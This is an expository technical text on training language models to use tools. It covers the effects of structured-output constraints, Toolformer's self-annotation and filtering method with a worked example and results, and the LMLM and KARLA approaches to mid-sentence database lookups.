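| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, most of the loss came from asking for a format. In the most closely matched comparison, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, test and format with a statistically clear effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. The mask did raise the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

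The three newer API models lost almost nothing when Lee and colleagues only requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under the mask came from formats other than JSON. In XML, it filled the answer field with placeholders about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. With one prompt, its mathematics score fell to 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for the older GPT-5 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON. All four API models are small or fast versions, so the results are weak evidence about the largest closed models.

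The loss probably occurs because a format request changes how the model works through a problem. In 71% of the comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free-text one, and correct answers most often turned wrong when the length changed greatly in either direction. Two remedies separated reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answered freely and then converted its answer in a second request, which clearly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened 2. In the other, the model used extended thinking before it wrote the formatted answer, which improved 43 and worsened 11. Some scores from the two-request version were higher than the original free-text scores, so the second request probably corrected some answers as well as reformatting them. The second request also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

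These experiments tested formatted answers, not tool calls. The structured answer usually had to contain the model's reasoning as well as its conclusion, whereas a call may need only a city and a date. Lee and colleagues note that constraints on function calls reflect what the tool requires, not just how the output should look, and caution against applying their results to them. Still, a constraint that starts only at the call delimiter lets the model reason first, much as their remedy does. A builder can check whether that is enough by running the same tasks with and without the mask and comparing how many tasks end correctly and how many calls the parser accepts.

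## Toolformer: a model that annotates its own training text

Toolformer trains a model on useful tool calls that the model wrote itself. Prompted with examples, the model first adds calls to ordinary web text, many of them useless. Software runs the calls, and a filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few words of the text easier to predict. After training on the remaining calls, the model makes similar ones with no examples in its prompt.

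LaMDA's training required annotated conversations, and TALM's required tasks with known answers. Schick and colleagues wrote only 18 short examples by hand, two to five for each tool, and checked the model's tool calls against the web text itself.

### The model, the text and the tools

The starting model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the text came from CCNet, a collection of web pages. A tool qualified if its input and output could be written as text and if a few demonstrations of its use were available. Schick and colleagues chose five:

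| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A question | A short answer from the Atlas model |
| Calculator | An expression with the four basic operations | The rounded result |
| Wikipedia search | A search term | A short passage, found by matching keywords |
| Translation | A phrase in any language | The phrase in English |
| Calendar | Nothing | The current date |

Most web pages have no good place for a calculation, so the researchers preselected text for some tools. For the calculator, they looked for three numbers close together, one of which could be calculated from the other two, or for phrases such as "total of" followed by a number. They also kept 1% of the other texts with at least three numbers. For the calendar, they used the date the page was created as the "current date" and estimated it from the page's web address. Only about 18% of pages had a usable date.

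### Sampling and running candidate calls

For each tool, the model receives a prompt $P(x)$ that contains an instruction, the handwritten examples and the text $x$ to annotate. The software then feeds in the same text again as the start of the answer. At every position $i$, it reads off the probability that the model would open a call there:

$$p_i = p_M(\text{opening delimiter} \mid P(x), x_{1:i-1})$$

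The software keeps positions where $p_i$ exceeds a sampling threshold $\tau_s$, normally 5%. If more than five positions qualify, it keeps the five with the highest probabilities. At each position, it inserts the opening bracket and has the model write up to five different calls, discarding any the model doesn't close. One text can therefore produce up to 25 candidates per tool. Good calculator and translation calls were rarer, so for those tools the researchers dropped the 5% minimum and allowed 20 positions with ten calls each.

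Because the prompt contains the whole text, the model can see what comes after the position where it is writing a call. This helps it write relevant calls, but it won't be able to look ahead when it later generates text. For example, it might learn to translate a phrase it has not yet reached. The researchers therefore removed translation calls whose input appeared only after the call.

Next, the software runs every candidate call and records the result as text. Because it runs the calls before checking whether they are useful, the method suits tools that only return information. A tool that sends emails or spends money would need a simulated version.

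### The filter

The filter measures how well the model predicts the text after position $i$ when it has some extra text $z$ in front of it:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

This is a weighted loss. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to it, and an unexpected token adds a lot. The weights fall with distance from the call:

$$w_t = \frac{\tilde{w}_t}{\sum_s \tilde{w}_s}, \qquad \tilde{w}_t = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2t)$$

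The first five tokens after the call get weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each divided by their sum of 3, and later tokens get zero. A call therefore scores well only if its result helps predict the tokens right after it.

For a call $c$ with result $r$, let $e(c, r)$ be the two written out as text, $e(c, \varepsilon)$ the call without its result, and $\varepsilon$ an empty string. The filter compares two losses:

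$$L_i^+ = L_i(e(c, r))$$

$$L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c, \varepsilon))\big)$$

It keeps the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f$$

where $\tau_f$ is the filtering threshold, normally 1.0. The difference on the left is the call's score.

The baseline $L_i^-$ is the better of two predictions made without the tool's result, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Both are necessary. A call's input can give away the coming words, especially since the model saw them while writing the call, so such a call would look useful compared only with "no call", even if the tool returned nothing of value. An irrelevant call might also confuse the model and make its predictions worse. If the baseline were only the call without its result, the result would get credit for undoing that damage.

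Toolformer puts the call before the whole text during scoring, but at position $i$ in the final training data. GPT-J had never trained on text containing calls, so a bracketed call in mid-sentence would have made the following words harder to predict, regardless of the call's result.

### A worked example

Schick and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City." The model considers a call before "the", and one candidate is the query `What other name is Pittsburgh known by?`, which returns "Steel City". We assume the next sentence begins with "It" so that there are five tokens to score. All probabilities here are illustrative, and the logarithms are natural.

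| Next token | Weight | Probability with no call | With the call but no result | With the call and its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Steel | 0.267 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| City | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| . | 0.133 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **1.65** | **1.54** | **0.42** |

The last column works out as

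$$L_i^+ = 0.333(0.22) + 0.267(0.22) + 0.200(0.05) + 0.133(0.92) + 0.067(2.30) \approx 0.42$$

The baseline is the smaller of 1.65 and 1.54, so the score is 1.54 − 0.42 = 1.12, and the call passes. Over three quarters of that score comes from the word "Steel".

The filter rejects the other two candidates in the table below. The second question also comes from the original illustration, while the third is an invented example of an input that gives away the answer.

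| Call and result | Loss with no call | Call only | Call and result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `What other name is Pittsburgh known by?` → Steel City | 1.65 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| `Which country is Pittsburgh in?` → United States | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.70 | −0.07 |
| `Is Pittsburgh called the Steel City?` → Yes | 1.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

If the third question were compared only with "no call", it would score 1.20, higher than the good one. But that score would come almost entirely from the words "Steel City" in the question, since the tool's answer, "Yes", added almost nothing.

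The score also depends on where the call is placed. If the good call came two tokens earlier, before "known as", the word "Steel" would have half its previous weight and "City" a third. With the same probabilities, the score would fall to 0.56 and the call would fail the filter.

Because the weights add up to 1, a score of $s$ means that the result multiplied the weighted geometric mean of the next five tokens' probabilities by $e^s$. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires a factor of about 1.6, a threshold of 1.0 about 2.7, and a threshold of 2.0 about 7.4.

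### What the filter kept

Schick and colleagues published ten scored calls, each with their own judgement of whether it was useful. Eight are below, with the threshold for each tool.

| Text before the call | Call and result | Text after the call | Score | Threshold | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A church window is said to be the oldest war memorial in the United Kingdom | Wikipedia search → a passage on the window and its builder, Sir Richard Assheton | Sir Richard Assheton | 5.49 | 1.0 | Yes |
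| Open on Friday, | Calendar → Thursday, March 9, 2017 | March 10 | 2.11 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The Nile has an approximate length of | Question answering → 6,853 km | 6,853 kilometers | 2.08 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Venus should be at 499 K rather than 735 K, which is | `735 / 499` → 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Catch this fast train to success! | Wikipedia search → a passage on the song "Fast Train" | Don't wait weeks | 0.92 | 1.0 | No |
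| A Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey | Translation → The Best Schools in Jersey | On this page you can search | 0.70 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Enjoy these pictures from the | Calendar → Friday, April 19, 2013 | Easter Egg Hunt | 0.33 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 85 patients (23%) were hospitalised alive. Of them, | `85 / 23` → 3.70 | 65% | −0.02 | 0.5 | No |

The filter correctly rejected the last call, which treats a percentage as an ordinary number and has nothing to do with the 65% that follows. It is harder to explain why the "fast train" call made the words "Don't wait weeks" about 2.5 times as likely, since a passage about a rock band's single should not help anyone predict them. That call passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at the 1.0 used for searches. The Easter call shows the opposite error, because its score was too low even though a date in April is a real clue.

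Schick and colleagues argue that some useless calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

A stricter threshold removes more accidental successes, but it also leaves less to train on:

| Tool | Examples at 0.5 | Examples at 1.0 | Examples at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 207,241 | 60,974 | 13,944 |
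| Calendar | 61,811 | 20,587 | 3,007 |
| Question answering | 51,987 | 18,526 | 5,135 |
| Translation | 3,156 | 1,034 | 229 |
| Calculator | 3,680 | 994 | 138 |

At the default threshold of 1.0, the calculator had only 994 examples and translation had 1,034, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 for those two tools. After they capped each tool at 25,000 examples, the calculator supplied only about one training example in twenty.

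### Fine-tuning on the annotated text

The software inserts each surviving call and its result into the original text at position $i$:

$$x^* = x_{1:i-1},\; e(c, r),\; x_{i:n}$$

For Pittsburgh this gives:

```
Pittsburgh is also known as [QA(What other name is Pittsburgh known by?) → Steel City] the Steel City.
```

Toolformer discards texts with no surviving call, then trains GPT-J on the rest with the model's usual objective of predicting each next token. The model learns when to call a tool by predicting the opening bracket, which tool to call and with what input by predicting the tool's name and input, and how to use the result by predicting the words after the closing bracket. It also learns to predict the result, even though the tool will supply it; later models mask those tokens during training.

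Training was short, lasting at most 2,000 steps of 128 examples each on eight GPUs. Every 500 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 held-out web texts, and they kept the version with the lowest perplexity.

Apart from the inserted calls, the training text was ordinary web text, which GPT-J could already predict, and the calls did not measurably harm that ability. With calls disabled, Toolformer had a perplexity of 10.5 on held-out CCNet text and 10.3 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. A control model trained on the same kind of web text without calls had the same values. The original GPT-J had 10.6 and 9.9, so Toolformer's higher perplexity on WikiText came from further training on web pages.

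The researchers did not measure perplexity with calls enabled because doing so was not feasible. To get the probability of a single word, they would have had to add up the probabilities for every call the model might have made just before it.

### Results

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer without examples in the prompt. They compared it with GPT-J, with Toolformer when its tool calls were disabled, and with the original GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and had no tools.

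| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| WebQuestions (WebQS) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
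| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| TempLAMA (facts that change) | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dateset (date questions) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

All scores are percentages, and the marking was lenient. For example, a T-REx answer counted as correct if the right word was among the first five words of the output, and on word problems only the first number was checked.

The model used the calculator on 97.9% of the word problems. With calls disabled, it scored 14.8% on ASDiv, while the control model trained without calls scored 9.6%. Training on annotated calculations therefore seems to have improved the model's own arithmetic. Enabling calls raised its score by another 25.6 points.

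On T-REx, the model sent 98.1% of the statements to the question-answering tool. The comparison with GPT-3 is therefore between a single model and a pair of models, one of which specialises in looking up facts. For the three general question sets, the researchers switched that tool off because Atlas, the model behind it, had trained on Natural Questions and would have made the task trivial. Toolformer then depended on Wikipedia search and scored lower than GPT-3.

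*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would match these gains. Its estimates for Toolformer ranged from no gain on translation to the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute, depending on the task.

#### Translation and dates

In the multilingual test, the model received a paragraph in English and a question about it in another language. A correct answer had to be in English, so translating the question should have helped.

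| Language | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| German | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Hindi | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Vietnamese | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Chinese | 18.2 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Arabic | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Calls helped in every language, but by less than two points. In German, Chinese and Arabic, further training on CCNet lowered the model's score by more than the translator raised it, so the original GPT-J did better. GPT-J scored between 23% and 27% when it received the same questions in English, so Toolformer achieved little of the possible gain. Toolformer used the translator on only 7.3% of Hindi questions, compared with at least 63.8% for the other languages.

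The calendar clearly helped on Dateset. The model called it for 54.8% of the questions, and its score rose from 5.9% to 27.3%. Many of the questions were easy once the model knew the current date, since 4,000 of the 9,400 were about a day no more than two days away. On TempLAMA, the model used the calendar for only 0.2% of the questions, and the improvement came from the two tools that look up facts.

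#### Model size and stronger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with four GPT-2 models and three of the tools. Models with 124 and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them. Tools began to help at around 775 million parameters, although smaller models gained something from Wikipedia search. TALM worked with 220 million parameters and SimpleTool with 500 million, so 775 million isn't a general minimum for tool use, but both were trained on examples of the tasks or calls they would face.

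Schick and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA, a stronger model with 7 billion parameters, and found that weak tools such as their Wikipedia search no longer helped. LLaMA without a calculator scored 41.0% on ASDiv, slightly above Toolformer with one. After training, Wikipedia search lowered LLaMA's TriviaQA score from 60.2% to 57.8%, while the stronger question-answering tool still raised its T-REx score from 41.8% to 55.5%.

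*Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning* (2024) retrained Toolformer on LLaMA-2 and compared it with a stronger baseline. The original test had asked for a number straight after the words "The answer is", which gave GPT-J no room to work through the problem. The new baseline was LLaMA-2 with eight worked examples in its prompt and no tool:

| Test | LLaMA-2-7B with worked examples | Toolformer on LLaMA-2-7B |
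|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| ASDiv | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| SVAMP | 38.4 | 37.1 |
| MAWPS | 60.5 | 59.8 |

Most of the calculator's apparent advantage had disappeared. One reason may be that web text contains little mathematics. But even after the researchers fine-tuned a chat version of the model on school mathematics problems, Toolformer scored only 36.0% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% for a version trained without tools. The large gains on GPT-J show that the method can teach a weak model to use a tool, but the same calculator would add much less to a better model.

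### Starting a call more readily

Toolformer's scores in the main results depend on a change to how the model generates text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so a call begins only when the opening bracket is the most likely token. Toolformer instead starts a call whenever the bracket is among the ten most likely tokens, still with a limit of one call per input.

This condition is very easy to meet because it depends only on the bracket's rank, not its probability. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 95% and the bracket 0.2%. If only eight other tokens are more likely than the bracket, the program still starts a call, even though "Paris" is far more likely.

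Schick and colleagues tested several cutoffs $k$, where $k = 1$ is greedy decoding and $k = 0$ means no calls:

| Test | $k$ | Inputs with a call | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a call | Accuracy without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 0 | 0% | 34.9 | – | 34.9 |
| T-REx | 1 | 40.3% | 47.8 | 53.0 | 44.3 |
| T-REx | 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| T-REx | 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 54.0 | 22.5 |
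| WebQS | 0 | 0% | 18.9 | – | 18.9 |
| WebQS | 1 | 8.5% | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| WebQS | 3 | 99.3% | 26.3 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| WebQS | 10 | 100% | 26.3 | 26.4 | – |

With greedy decoding, the model was more likely to skip a tool call when it could complete the statement correctly without one. On T-REx, it scored 44.3% on the statements it completed without a call, compared with 34.9% across all statements when it had no tool. These figures imply that it would have got only about 21% of the remaining statements right without the tool, compared with the 53% it got with it.

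At $k = 10$ this pattern reversed. The model called a tool for nearly every statement, and it got only 22.5% of the rest right. The bracket's rank no longer separated statements the model could get right without a call from those it couldn't.

Overall accuracy still rose because the question-answering tool was better than GPT-J on most inputs. On WebQS, greedy decoding used search for 8.5% of the questions and gained almost nothing, while calling search on every question raised the score to 26.3%. The main results therefore show that GPT-J could write usable queries and use the answers, but they are much weaker evidence that it had learned when to call a tool.

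Raising $k$ from 3 to 10 also brought little benefit. On T-REx, the model made calls for another 15% of inputs, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On WebQS, accuracy didn't change. A builder who pays for each call should choose the cutoff by testing on a sample of real inputs, and could require a minimum probability for the bracket instead of a rank.

### Limitations and their causes

Toolformer can't use one tool's result as the input to another. For example, getting the date from the calendar and then asking which club Cristiano Ronaldo belonged to at that time would help it complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for". The model generated the training calls for each tool independently, so no example showed one call building on another. The limit of one call per input would have prevented such a chain anyway. Later models learned to chain calls from examples with several steps.

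Toolformer also can't refine a search. The keyword search often returned passages that did not match the query well, and a person would have tried different words or looked at the next result. Toolformer's training examples contain a query, a single passage and then the rest of the text. None include a failed search followed by a better one, so the model has to continue with whatever passage it gets.

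The decision to call a tool is sensitive to wording because it depends on the probability of one token, the opening bracket, which depends on all the words before it. Rephrasing a question can move the bracket from the tenth most likely token to the eleventh and so prevent the call, even though answering the question requires the same information.

For some tools, the method needs a lot of text. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents to get a few thousand calculator examples. Such examples are rare because a page must contain a calculation whose inputs come before its result, the model must write the right expression, and the result must be hard enough to predict without the calculator that the call clears the threshold. The last condition gets harder to meet as models improve. LLaMA was already good at simple arithmetic and produced only 401 calculator examples from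 about half of the text, too few for it to learn to use the tool. The researchers suggest repeating the process with the trained model, much as TALM did. Using text with more mathematics would also help.

Finally, the method ignores how much time or computation a call takes. The filter measures only how much a call improves prediction, so it applies the same kind of test to a slow web search and an instant calculation, and training does not teach the model to prefer the faster one. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) compared Toolformer's average gain over GPT-J with the computation it required. Toolformer gained 30.4 points on mathematics and 5.8 on question answering, but lost 0.2 points on the multilingual test despite using a similar amount of computation.

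The model also has to wait for each mid-sentence call to return. On HotpotQA, the retrained Toolformer in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning* took 2.35 seconds per question, compared with 2.07 for prompting without a tool. That paper's own method has the model write its whole line of reasoning with placeholders such as `y1`, then fills them in. It took 1.90 seconds and was more accurate. A builder who wants to keep Toolformer's filter could raise the threshold for slow tools, so that calls to them have to bring a larger improvement.

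### Predicting text and helping a user

The filter keeps calls whose results make the existing text easier to predict, which is only a proxy for being useful to a user. The "fast train" passage improved the prediction without telling the reader anything relevant. The filter can also drop a call that returns a correct answer. Suppose an old web page gives a city's population as 400,000 and the tool returns the current figure of 450,000. The correct result makes the page's number less likely, so the filter drops the call, but it would keep the call if the tool returned the outdated figure.

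The filter also can't measure much of what users want from tools, because it scores a call only by whether it helps predict the text that follows. A web page may mention a hotel booking, but predicting the next words on the page doesn't test whether a call would have booked the right room. A call that only confirms what the model would already have predicted also scores poorly, although a user might want an important figure checked.

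A more direct test is to run a task with and without the tool and compare the outcomes. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) defines a call's true usefulness this way. It found that tools often help when the model does poorly alone but can make results worse when the model doesn't need them. In one task, the cases where gpt-oss-120b called a tool only partly overlapped with those where the tool improved the outcome. This test requires tasks whose results can be scored, whereas Toolformer's filter works on any text.

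The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) places Toolformer near the start of a line of training methods that later used synthetic calls checked by running them, and then reinforcement learning based on task outcomes.

Prediction gain can also be used during training as a reward for reasoning, rather than beforehand to select examples. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward was the increase in the log probability of the correct token, compared with a slightly older copy of the model that predicted it without the thought. Across a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.0% after this training and 30.9% after ordinary training on the same number of tokens. After both versions received the same further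 training on reasoning problems, the lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6.

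## Training models to look up facts in mid-sentence

GPT-J had already learned many facts from its training text before Toolformer taught it to call tools. Two later projects instead keep facts in a database and train a model to fetch each one mid-sentence when it is needed. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on text annotated with database lookups. They call such a model an LMLM. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, fine-tuned existing models to query a database that others had already built.

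### Annotating Wikipedia with lookups

The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" contains two kinds of knowledge. The general fact that people have birth dates helps with many other sentences, so the model should learn it. The specific date helps with very few. LMLM moves such specific facts into a database of triples, each made up of an entity (Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and a value (August 15, 1769).

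The training text was about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To avoid paying a large model to annotate all of it, Zhao and colleagues taught a smaller one:

1. GPT-4o added lookups and their values to 1,000 seed documents (an appendix counts 2,000 passages).
2. A "corrector", a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained only briefly on GPT-4o's annotations, measured how predictable each lookup was. The researchers discarded those whose entity or relation fell in the least predictable tenth.
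3. An "annotator", another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the cleaned examples and then annotated the whole corpus.

The corrector was necessary because GPT-4o could see the entire passage and sometimes wrote a query that nobody could have thought of from the preceding words alone. A model that writes from left to right can't learn to make such a query. Toolformer had the same problem with translation calls and solved it with a rule for that one tool.

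The annotations also supplied the database, which holds 54.6 million triples covering 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million different relations. The high number of relations reflects the annotator's loose wording. One page might have "Birth Date" and another "Date of Birth", and an exact search would miss many facts, so LMLM uses fuzzy matching. The software turns the query into a vector, finds the most similar stored triple and returns its value if the similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise it reports that the value is unknown.

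Zhao and colleagues also tried a prefix tree that let the model write only queries present in the database. This guaranteed a match but made the generated biographies less accurate, probably because the tree could force the model to pick an entry that didn't fit the sentence.

### Leaving the result out of the loss

When the model writes the Napoleon sentence, four special tokens divide up the lookup. The third column shows which tokens the model learns to predict in training:

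| Part of the sequence | Who writes it in use | Counts in training? |
|---|---|---|
| `Napoleon was born on` | Model | Yes |
| Start marker | Model | Yes |
| `Napoleon`, separator, `Birth_Date` | Model | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | Model | Yes |
| `August 15, 1769` | Software | No |
| End marker | Software | No |
| `August 15, 1769.` | Model | Yes |

This is loss masking. KARLA uses the same objective, with a mask $m_t$ that is 0 for the tokens of the result span and 1 for all others:

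$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its lookups. The model still reads the masked tokens. It just gets no reward for predicting them.

The date appears twice in the table. The first time, the context contains only the query, so the model could predict the date only if it had memorised it, and the mask removes the incentive to do that. The second time, the date is already in the context, and copying it is much easier than remembering it. The model therefore learns to write the query and copy the date.

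Schick and colleagues did not mask tool results in the training loss. This probably did little harm because they trained an already pretrained model on only tens of thousands of examples. Over a whole pretraining corpus, the same objective would have taught the model to memorize the database.

Zhao and colleagues tested the mask's effect using a set of facts about invented authors. The model soon predicted the returned values well with ordinary training, but its loss on them stayed high with the mask.

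### What LMLM gained from its database

The main test was FactScore, which breaks generated biographies into claims and measures the share that a reference source supports. An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the same model trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. On T-REx, a set of incomplete factual statements also used to test Toolformer, lookups raised accuracy from 52.0% to 58.1%.

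With the database switched off, the LMLM dropped to 12.8% on FactScore and 38.5% on T-REx, below the ordinary model on both. It clearly relied on the database for many facts. But its T-REx score shows that it had either retained a good number of facts or could predict them from the rest of the statement.

The researchers helped the model start lookups by raising the probability of the lookup markers for the biographies and forcing a lookup at the gap on T-REx. As with Toolformer's top-ten rule, the scores are therefore better evidence that the model can fetch and use a fact than that it can start lookups at the right points.

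A model can also look up the wrong fact. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, a smaller LMLM wrote "On", looked up which club he had joined, and received "Kawasaki Frontale". The sentence needed a date, so the model wrote "July 30, 2015", which did not come from the lookup.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a 355-million-parameter LMLM with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant passages before the model starts writing and puts them in the prompt. LMLM did better on FactScore, at 23.9% against 20.1%, but RAG did much better on T-REx, at 75.8% against 58.7%. Differences in training may have helped LMLM, which had trained on Wikipedia for eight passes, while the RAG system used the original GPT-2. The choice of test may have helped RAG on T-REx, whose statements overlap with Wikipedia, so a retrieved passage may contain the missing words verbatim.

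A database also makes facts easy to remove. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget some of the invented authors, the researchers only had to delete those authors' entries. The model needed no further training and kept its other abilities. This worked because the researchers had put all the facts about those authors into the database. If a model has also learned a fact from unannotated text, deleting the database entry would not remove that fact from the model.

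### KARLA's relation tokens and failure token

LMLM needs a new model and builds its own database. Crespin and colleagues instead started with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two curated databases: YAGO, which has 109 million general facts, and PrimeKG, which has about 4 million medical facts.

Each relation has its own token, which makes 99 tokens for YAGO. In "Elvis Presley won the Grammy Award", the model writes the first four words, then the token for the award relation, then a subject span with "Elvis Presley" between two markers. To match this name to a database entry, the software finds ten candidates by vector similarity, and a small language model picks the one that fits the context. The software then inserts a result span that contains "Grammy Award" and a short description of it, and the model continues writing. In LMLM the model copies the value into its sentence,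 whereas in KARLA the inserted value is part of the sentence, so the model can't misquote it.

The description helps with things the model hasn't encountered before. A reader who doesn't recognize "9-hydroxyrisperidone" would know to ask what it treats only after learning that it is a drug. For the same reason, the software adds descriptions to the names in the user's prompt before generation begins.

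If several values match, the software picks one at random. This works for a biography, where any award will do, but not for a question about which award somebody won in a particular year, because the query can't specify a year.

Natural text mentions some relations constantly and others almost never, so Crespin and colleagues generated their training text from the database. A program sampled groups of facts about one entity at a time, so that each relation came up between 1,000 and 2,000 times. GPT-5 mini then turned each group into an encyclopedia-style paragraph with the queries in place. For YAGO, this produced 36,929 paragraphs. When the target was 100 or fewer examples per relation, the models wrote almost no correct queries. Their accuracy jumped when the target was 500.

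In 10% of the training queries, a failure token replaced the result. This taught the model to finish the sentence from memory when the database has no answer, which LMLM was not trained to do. The application can also use the token to identify facts that lack a source, which matters because the model's memory is often wrong. When every query failed, a 4-billion-parameter KARLA model answered only 24.7% of questions about obscure subjects correctly.

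### Charging the model for its queries

Perplexity is the usual way to check a language model's predictions, but lookups complicate it. Take a sentence of 10 tokens on which an ordinary model has a total loss of 20. Its perplexity is $e^{20/10} = 7.4$. With a lookup, the loss on the same tokens falls to 10, but the model also has to write a 6-token query at a loss of 5. These numbers are invented, as are those in the last column, which adds 20 predictable tokens to the query at a loss of 0.1 each:

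| How to score the model with lookups | Short query | Padded query |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the query | $e^{10/10} = 2.7$ | $e^{10/10} = 2.7$ |
| Average over all tokens the model writes | $e^{15/16} = 2.6$ | $e^{17/36} = 1.6$ |
| Normalised perplexity | $e^{15/10} = 4.5$ | $e^{17/10} = 5.5$ |

Ignoring the query makes lookups look free. An ordinary average is worse, because padding the query with easy tokens improves the score. Normalised perplexity adds the loss on the query but still divides by $N$, the length of the original text:

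$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{norm}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_j \mid \tilde{x}_{<j})\right)$$

The mask again removes the result, which the software supplies. A lookup now lowers perplexity only if it reduces the loss on the text by more than the query adds.

Zhao and colleagues found that LMLM beat the ordinary model on this measure and on two that exclude the query. KARLA's 4-billion-parameter version also did better on the same test, with a normalised perplexity of 5.32 on YAGO text, compared with 6.27 for a model fine-tuned on the same paragraphs without queries. When all its queries failed, the figure rose to 6.54, so the gain came from the returned facts and not from the format. KARLA did worse, at 7.61, on the same paragraphs with no queries in them, because it had learned to predict a query before a fact.

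The normalised measure is itself biased. It makes the text look less likely than it is, because it counts only one way of producing it. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to LMLM, points out that the model could have produced the same text with lookups in other places or with none. The paper therefore treats the normalised figure as a worst case and the figure that leaves out the probability of starting a lookup as a best case, with the true value in between. Its model beat an ordinary one even in the worst case.

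### Factual accuracy and edited facts

Crespin and colleagues tested KARLA with YAGO on FactScore and on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects. Their version of RAG put every YAGO fact about the subject into the prompt.

| Setup | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 4B | FactScore, 0.6B | FactScore, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 16.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| All facts about the subject in the prompt | 54.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 56.8 |
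| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.9 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| KARLA without descriptions in the prompt | 56.0 | 67.0 | 24.5 | 39.1 |
| KARLA, every query fails | 17.7 | 24.7 | 23.2 | 33.8 |

KARLA did far better than RAG on short answers and about as well on biographies. Its biographies contained more claims, though, with an average of about 41 compared with 33 for RAG at 4 billion parameters.

The last two rows show that KARLA depends on its descriptions as well as its queries. For the smallest model's biographies, descriptions or working queries alone barely helped, but together they more than doubled the score. The model apparently has to know what kind of thing it is writing about before it can choose sensible queries.

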